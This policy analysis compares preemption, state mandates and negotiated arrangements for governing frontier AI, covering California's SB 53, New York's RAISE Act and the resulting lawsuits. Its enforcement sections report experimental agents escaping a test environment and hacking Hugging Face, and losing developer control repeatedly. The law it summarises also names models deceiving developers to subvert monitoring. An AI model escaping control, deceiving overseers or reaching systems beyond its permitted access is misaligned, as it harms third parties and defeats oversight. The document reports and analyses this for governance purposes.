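# Trade-offs among preemption, mandates and public-private arrangements for frontier AI

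## Three ways to govern frontier AI and four tests for comparing them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Governments have three broad ways of dealing with these models and their developers, the companies that train them and decide when to release them. A national government can override the laws of lower governments (preemption), impose compulsory duties (mandates), or agree on terms with developers (negotiated arrangements). American politicians fought over all three in 2025 and 2026, often within a single bill or presidential order.

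Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, treat frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take a lot of data and computing power to build and can serve many applications. The report's examples of frontier models from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. Because the most capable models keep changing, a law needs a threshold to define which models it covers. Legislators often base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but they could also use the number of users. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise lawmakers to make it possible to replace the metric as well as update the cutoff.

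Lawmakers single these models out because they could cause very serious harm. One worry is misuse. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes state bills on frontier models as targeting the risk that a model could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Another worry is loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, but note that experts disagree about how likely this is. The third worry is national security. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the US executive order of 2 June 2026 refers to "new national security considerations" arising from the cyber capabilities of advanced models.

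### The three approaches

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

A mandate is a legal duty on developers, enforced by penalties or orders. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to write a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, considers this a light burden because every frontier developer already wrote and published one.

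A negotiated arrangement is a set of terms that government and developers agree on, such as a testing agreement, a contract or a public pledge. Under the June 2026 order, developers may choose to give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

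Preemption, mandates and negotiated arrangements can be combined, though people often argue about them as if they were rivals. Preemption determines which level of government makes the rules, a mandate determines what developers must do, and a negotiated arrangement secures what the government wants by consent rather than compulsion. One statute could therefore require incident reports, cancel state laws on incident reports, and leave the details of model testing to agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) proposes a package of this kind, in which Congress would protect whistleblowers at AI companies, require transparency from frontier developers, and displace only state laws on those two subjects.

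Politics also leads lawmakers to combine the approaches. Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress handled earlier technologies, from aircraft to genetically modified food, and found that it seldom preempted state law without putting a federal rule in its place. Deals came when supporters of regulation could bargain with an industry that feared many state requirements more than a single federal one. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food, for example, led to a federal mandate, but not the one its supporters wanted. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal statute that barred state labelling rules and substituted a much weaker national standard.

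### How federal law displaces state law

Federal officials cannot displace a state law merely because they prefer a different policy, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out. Only federal law can do that, and *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), written for members of Congress, sets out the several ways it can.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation states that it overrides state law. How much state law it overrides depends on the exact wording. Congress has barred states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court applied that phrase to strike down California rules even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal requirements.

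Courts infer field preemption, without an explicit statement from Congress, when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Even a state rule that agrees with federal law must give way in a preempted field, so courts draw the field's boundaries narrowly. Nuclear safety is a preempted field, but the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until adequate waste storage existed, because the state's motive was economic.

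Conflict preemption comes in two forms. In the simpler one, nobody can obey both laws. Adkins and colleagues cite the Court's example of a federal law that forbids selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that forbids selling those with less than 8%. In the other, called obstacle preemption, people can obey both laws, but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Court used this reasoning in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) to block state lawsuits over a missing airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. It refused to block them in a later seatbelt case, where the choice served no important federal purpose. Obstacle preemption may be the weakest support for a future AI policy. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon it, although this was still a minority view in 2023.

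### One incident under three regimes

Suppose a state requires developers to report any serious safety incident within 72 hours, while a federal rule allows 15 days. A developer that discovers an incident at noon on Monday 1 June would have to report it by noon on Thursday 4 June under the state rule and by Tuesday 16 June under the federal rule.

Congress could make the federal rule a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in force, or a ceiling, which states may not exceed. Or it could forbid state rules without enacting any federal reporting duty.

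| Regime | State's 72-hour rule | Federal 15-day rule | Last lawful day to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | In force | In force | 4 June |
| Ceiling | Void | In force | 16 June |
| Ban on state rules, no federal duty | Void | Does not exist | None; the developer may stay silent |

Under the federal floor, a developer can usually satisfy both governments with one early report, provided that they want the same information. The federal deadline then matters mainly in states with a slower rule or none. Under the federal ceiling, the state loses its faster warning but may still be able to enforce a deadline that matches the federal one. The Supreme Court has read two statutes that bar state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones as allowing state duties that match the federal ones, even where the state adds its own remedies. So a state might adopt the 15-day deadline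 as its own and let injured people sue when a developer misses it.

Under the ban, the developer can choose whether to report the incident. Other laws may still apply to the incident itself, depending on how Congress words the ban. One version of the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that do not single out AI.

If Congress enacted the 15-day rule without saying whether it displaced state law, a court would have to decide whether the 72-hour rule survived. A developer could comply with both laws by reporting on 4 June. It would need to show that the 72-hour rule was an obstacle to the federal one, perhaps because regulators chose 15 days to give companies time to investigate. If regulators chose 15 days merely for convenience, the seatbelt case suggests that the state rule would stand. A single reporting rule would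 also be much too narrow to occupy a field.

A developer that believes federal law overrides a state rule must still comply until a court sets the rule aside, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) explains. In a dispute over the scope of a ceiling, a cautious developer would still file by Thursday.

Some designs fall in between. When Congress overrode state limits on vehicle emissions in 1967, it let only California seek a waiver, and carmakers adapted to two standards. Hung (2026) proposes a balance between federal and state authority over AI that includes both waivers and federal baselines.

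### Whether Congress can ban state rules and put nothing in their place

Lawyers disagree about whether the bare ban is constitutional. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, Congress may regulate private conduct but may not order states to pass laws or forbid them from doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* traces the doctrine up to *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that stopped states from legalising sports betting. According to an essay in Just Security, the statute's fatal flaw was that it did not regulate any private action. Fu and Phillips-Robins similarly read *Murphy* as requiring a federal scheme that governs what private actors do.

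In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs thinks a broad ban would be bad policy but lawful. *Murphy* allows a federal law that "confers rights on private actors" as well as one that restricts them, and a ban could confer a right not to be subject to state AI laws. Riggs points to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids state laws on airline prices, routes and services. The Court in *Murphy* understood that Act as giving airlines a federal right. The dispute is over whether immunity from a category of state law counts as such a right.

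Riggs seems to have the better reading of the opinion, but the airline statute is a weaker precedent than it first appears. It covered a few well-understood subjects in an industry that governments had regulated for decades, and, as Bullock notes in *AI Federalism*, it left most state aviation law in place. A ban on nearly all AI-specific state law would be far broader than anything in that line of cases.

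### Four tests and the questions under them

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that every framework for comparing policies builds in choices about what to measure and how to weigh it, and that analysts should make those choices visible. Its instrument scores how strongly a proposal emphasises aims such as safety, national security and civil rights, but does not judge whether the proposal would work. The four tests below assess results and process. They give no separate weight to civil rights, which readers concerned about discriminatory uses of AI may consider a serious omission.

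| Test | Questions that evidence can answer |
|---|---|
| Strategic effectiveness: does the approach reduce severe risk and serve national security? | Does it cover the models and conduct that create the risk, and can officials update it? Does the government learn of a danger early enough to act? Can developers avoid it by moving or declining, or can foreign rivals cancel the gain? |
| Legitimacy of process: does a proper authority make the rules openly and fairly? | Did the body that acted have authority? Did it publish its rules and reasons, and hear the people affected? Do similar developers receive similar treatment? |
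| Preservation of innovation: does the approach keep delay, cost and uncertainty down? | How long does it hold up a release, and what does compliance cost? Can a developer tell in advance what it must do? Do small developers bear a heavier share? |
| Durability under legal challenge: would the approach survive in court? | Which statute or constitutional power supports it? How have courts treated comparable measures? |

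Evidence under these headings varies in quality. A count of days lost to a government review is stronger evidence than a company's forecast of delay, and a court ruling is stronger than a law firm's prediction. Bullock wrote in late 2025 that fears of state overregulation were still speculative, since the state AI laws then in effect put no significant burden on developers. That judgement can change as new duties take effect, which is a good reason to keep measured burdens separate from expected ones.

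Survival in court also differs from survival of an election. A president can withdraw an executive order that no judge would ever strike down.

Four legal limits come up repeatedly under the durability test:

- The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law.
- The dormant Commerce Clause, a limit that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce, stops states from favouring local businesses over outside ones and, more rarely, from burdening interstate trade out of all proportion to the local benefit.
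- The First Amendment restricts government power to suppress speech or to compel it, and a duty to disclose information can be a form of compelled speech.
- A federal agency can impose duties or displace state law only where a statute gives it the authority.

### Where the tests pull against one another

Models change faster than legislatures act, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. A government that wants to keep up will be tempted to skip the slow parts of lawmaking, which are mostly the parts that make it public. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The argument for secrecy is that a published test of hacking ability might help attackers or let developers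 train their models to pass it. But if the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot challenge it, and a small developer may not know how close its models are to meeting it.

Timing is a related difficulty. Carvão and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma: governments can steer a technology early in its life, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, change has become difficult. An early ceiling helps innovation by sparing developers conflicting state rules, but it also ends the state experiments that might have shown which rules reduce risk. Bullock compares dividing authority over AI now to dividing authority over electricity within five or ten years of its invention. The comparison is persuasive for AI as a whole, but less so for the training of frontier models. Fu and Phillips-Robins find the case for federal rules strongest there, because the market is national and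 the federal government has been building expertise that most states lack.

Flexibility can make a law less durable. If a statute sets a fixed computation threshold, developers know whether it applies to them and courts have a definite rule to enforce, but the threshold may soon cover the wrong models. Congress could instead let an agency set the threshold, but the more loosely Congress defines the agency's power, the easier it is for a challenger to argue that the agency exceeded it.

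A voluntary agreement is quick to make, and a developer that has signed willingly has little reason to sue. But the agreement holds only as long as the developer wants to stay in it, and the most reckless company is the most likely to refuse. Close cooperation gives governments technical knowledge they need, but it also gives large developers a chance to shape the terms in their own favor. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the firms it covers, because they care far more about its details than scattered consumers do. Bommasani and colleagues would draw on industry expertise and have outsiders verify what the companies claim, which protects against some of this influence but takes more time and paperwork.

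## State mandates in California and New York

California passed the first American statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which it rewrote in March 2026 to be more like California's law, and Illinois added a third statute in July 2026. The mandates are fairly mild. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks, follow those published practices, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither California nor New York lets officials keep a model off the market because they think it is too dangerous.

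### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harms and to keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in part that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

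After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out how the state should regulate frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of SB 53. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote the group's report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 around the report's advice on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0.

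Amendments then narrowed the bill. An earlier version required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The Assembly committee had delayed this requirement until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require audits. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, later amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced public disclosure of the risks of internal use with confidential summaries.

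The process that led to SB 53 was strong on legitimacy. The governor gave reasons for vetoing SB 1047, experts published their advice, and elected lawmakers amended the new bill in public. But most of the amendments made it harder for outsiders to check on developers. Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models also applies to SB 53, which he signed.

### How SB 53 works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore qualifies, though neither stage would reach the threshold alone. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model should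 not count as a "frontier developer", because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computation.

Most of the demanding duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from its internal use of a model.

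The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

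SB 53 lets a developer set its own risk thresholds and choose its own safeguards, but the developer must then comply with the framework it publishes. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The state can therefore turn a company's voluntary promises into legal duties without writing technical standards, which keeps the law flexible as models change. But making these promises enforceable also gives the company a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

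A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of third-party evaluators. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish alongside a model. There is no waiting period between publishing the report and releasing the model.

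Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

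- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which together make up the model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

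The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The rules don't cover an engineer who works on something else and notices a problem, who has to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

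Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but faces no civil penalty under the Act if it doesn't. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so a single fine would matter mostly because of bad publicity.

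SB 53 also preempts local law, overriding any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It is much more accommodating of federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will meet the federal standard instead, and the state treats it as complying. A developer that makes this declaration but fails to meet the federal standard violates California law.

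Because guidance documents qualify, California could make a voluntary federal reporting standard enforceable against developers that choose this route. The route covers only incident reporting, so those developers would still have to publish a framework. Under another clause, no part of the Act applies where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A federal agency and a developer could therefore agree to secrecy terms that override California's disclosure rules.

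### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowers the fines.

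The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's computation and revenue thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The important differences are in timing, penalties and administration.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
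| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No |
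| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| First official summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

From January 2027, a developer active in both states will have to meet New York's deadline. It will also have less time to investigate before deciding whether to report, because New York's reporting period can start once the developer has grounds to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it is not certain. New York also lets developers comply through equivalent federal rules, but a federal 15-day deadline that satisfied California would presumably be too long for New York. A developer that uses New York's federal option must also send the state a copy of each federal report when it files the report.

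New York set up more administrative machinery than California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its major owners and contact people. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or about $365,000 for a full year.

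This gives New York a better chance of keeping its reporting rules current. But neither state has clearly let officials change the computation threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and New York's office must recommend any changes it thinks the law needs. The legislatures would still have to act on those recommendations.

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first law to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check every year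 whether a large developer has complied with its own framework. These audits can catch a developer that breaks its commitments, but they won't strengthen a weak framework. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California has moved back toward outside verification. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

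State frontier safety laws so far give little support to the common argument that federal preemption is needed to prevent a patchwork of conflicting rules. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three statutes substantially harmonised and calls the result a de facto national compliance standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the same approach under the name "reverse federalism". The patchwork argument could strengthen if New York's office uses its rulemaking power freely or other states write audit rules that differ from Illinois's.

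### What compliance costs

The evidence on cost is qualitative. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a fair estimate would count only the work the laws added. For a large developer in California, this includes quarterly summaries of internal risk, an incident-reporting procedure, an anonymous channel for employees, and the legal review needed once breaking published promises carries penalties. New York adds registration and fees. The annual audits in Illinois may well cost more than any of these, but they do not start until 2028.

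The computation threshold excludes most small companies because reaching it is so expensive. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower this cost, so the threshold will gradually reach less wealthy companies, though they will avoid the framework duty until their revenue passes $500 million. California's law does well on preservation of innovation because it imposes no delay, spares smaller firms most of the work and requires large ones to do much that they were already doing.

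### Enforcement after the Hugging Face incident

SB 53's reporting system has so far produced little public information. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The clearest evidence of how the mandate performs comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

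OpenAI may not have had to report the hack under SB 53. The hack caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests it caused $1 billion in damage. That leaves only the provision on models that deceive their developers. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents used deception against OpenAI, whether the test was designed to provoke it, and whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear whether the law, which was written partly to give warning of losses of control, covers an event that many people regarded as a landmark example. The duty to publish risk assessments doesn't help much either, because it applies when a developer releases a model, and these models were still experimental.

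A reporting deadline that runs from discovery is also of little use if the developer doesn't notice what its models are doing. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, the California Department of Justice says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The department also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned some of what it knows about these incidents through investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September 2026, according to the department's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, according to CyberScoop's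 *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

Bonta's complaint relies on older and broader laws. Its caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. The caption does not cite SB 53, although a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which resembles conduct that violates SB 53.

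The difference in remedies probably explains much of the choice. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek only money, capped at $1 million per violation. But Lecher (2026) reported in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its business practices as well as pay penalties. SB 53 expressly preserves such remedies under other laws. OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and investing more in monitoring.

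The result is mixed at best for strategic effectiveness. The state acted within months, and the threat of a court order may do more to change OpenAI's testing than a fine would. But it acted after the harm had occurred, when the case was already public. A better definition of a reportable incident would include any unauthorised access to outside computers by a model that has escaped its developer's controls, whether or not anyone was hurt.

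### Private suits under California law

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue. Private groups have turned to other California statutes. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

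LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids anyone from knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. OpenAI could reply that the agents acted on their own and without its knowledge. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also invokes a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

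That law removes one defence, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI may also argue that the law doesn't apply, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed a far more ambitious suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They want a judge to forbid the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best as of that day. They also want to ban AI systems from autonomously directing research into more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

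The nonprofit plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter an unlawful practice, so the nonprofits plausibly have standing.

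Winning the order the plaintiffs want would be much harder. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of control problems substantial but doubts that it justifies this injunction. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means for models that improve in some skills and not others, and then supervise research at five companies indefinitely. The order would not bind foreign developers or American ones outside the suit. It would also use a general statute about business practices to impose a pause that California's legislature has never voted for, and the legitimacy of that should worry even people who favour a pause. The suit could still have some effect without succeeding, because the companies may have to hand over internal safety documents if it survives their first attempts to dismiss it.

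### Whether the First Amendment permits these disclosures

SB 53 and the RAISE Act work largely by requiring companies to publish information, so compelled speech is an obvious ground for challenging them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law compels speech with particular content, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Businesses get less protection when they describe what they sell. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government may require them to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their goods or services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome.

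xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, has brought a case that may show how this doctrine applies to AI developers. It challenged a separate California law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. xAI argues that this compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The refusal is encouraging for the state, but it is a preliminary ruling and does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

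A final win for California would protect some parts of SB 53 better than others. A model's release date, languages and intended uses are facts about a product, much like a description of its training data. Incident reports are also mostly factual and go confidentially to a state agency, so they resemble the reports that many regulated industries file.

The safety framework and risk assessments that SB 53 requires are more exposed to a First Amendment challenge. A developer must say which capabilities could cause a catastrophe and whether its safeguards are adequate, and experts disagree about both. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that two California laws probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to give opinions of this sort. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned reports on how social media companies define and police categories such as hate speech, and *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned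 reports on the risk that online services would expose children to harmful material. A developer challenging SB 53 would argue that its views on catastrophic risk are just as much a matter of opinion.

California has good arguments for defending SB 53 in court. The social media laws put pressure on companies to restrict their users' lawful speech, while SB 53 addresses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own thresholds and redact trade secrets, which makes it less vulnerable than a law that forces companies to reveal how they built a product. The duty to follow a framework regulates conduct, not just speech. These differences make the framework requirements more likely than not to survive, though the Ninth Circuit's decision in the xAI case could change the odds.

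The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk raises a narrower constitutional question. Governments can punish false claims in advertising, but a chief executive who plays down AI risk in a newspaper article is taking part in a public debate. The Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should prevent most abusive prosecutions but doesn't resolve the constitutional question.

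The Justice Department is also campaigning against state AI laws, and bills in Congress would displace California's and New York's whatever courts decide about speech. New York limited its Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it withstand legal challenges. Both states made their laws severable, so a court can strike down one provision and leave the others in force. If a court struck down the requirement to publish risk assessments, California could still enforce its incident-reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections.

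## The 2025 presidential order against state AI laws

Congress could have blocked the state frontier laws before any of them passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Senate leaders rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, because Senate rules limit budget bills to fiscal matters. A late compromise would have shortened the ban to five years, but it failed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

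Fewer senators opposed preemption than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. But supporters also failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn. As late as April 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) described legislative efforts to preempt state AI laws as unsuccessful.

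On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that 50 state regulatory regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models. He wanted Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard", and told federal officials to act against "onerous" state laws until it did.

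### What the order told officials to do

The order assigned tasks to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the president's advisers.

| Step | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce Department publishes a list of onerous state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still missing on 29 April |
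| Commerce Department makes states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Cannot affect any state until the list exists |
| FCC considers a federal reporting and disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list | The 90 days start only when the list appears |
| FTC explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Draft issued on 1 July |
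| White House advisers recommend a preemption statute to Congress | None | Framework issued in March 2026 |

Only the Justice Department met a deadline that was well within its control. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a one-page memo from the attorney general, made challenging state AI laws the task force's "sole responsibility". It put the attorney general or a designee in charge and drew members from the department's senior offices and its Civil Division.

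The overdue Commerce Department list matters because the broadband penalty and the FCC proceeding both depend on it. The order required the list to include laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category is most likely to include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Trump also told his advisers not to recommend that Congress preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how states buy and use AI. The order has no such exemption for frontier safety laws. The exemptions also do not restrict the task force, which can still sue over a child safety law.

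### Why state laws stayed in force

An executive order directs the president's subordinates. It can displace a state law only if a federal statute or the Constitution gives the president that power, and Trump cited no AI statute that grants it. The 2025 order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer sued under SB 53 could not use it as a defence.

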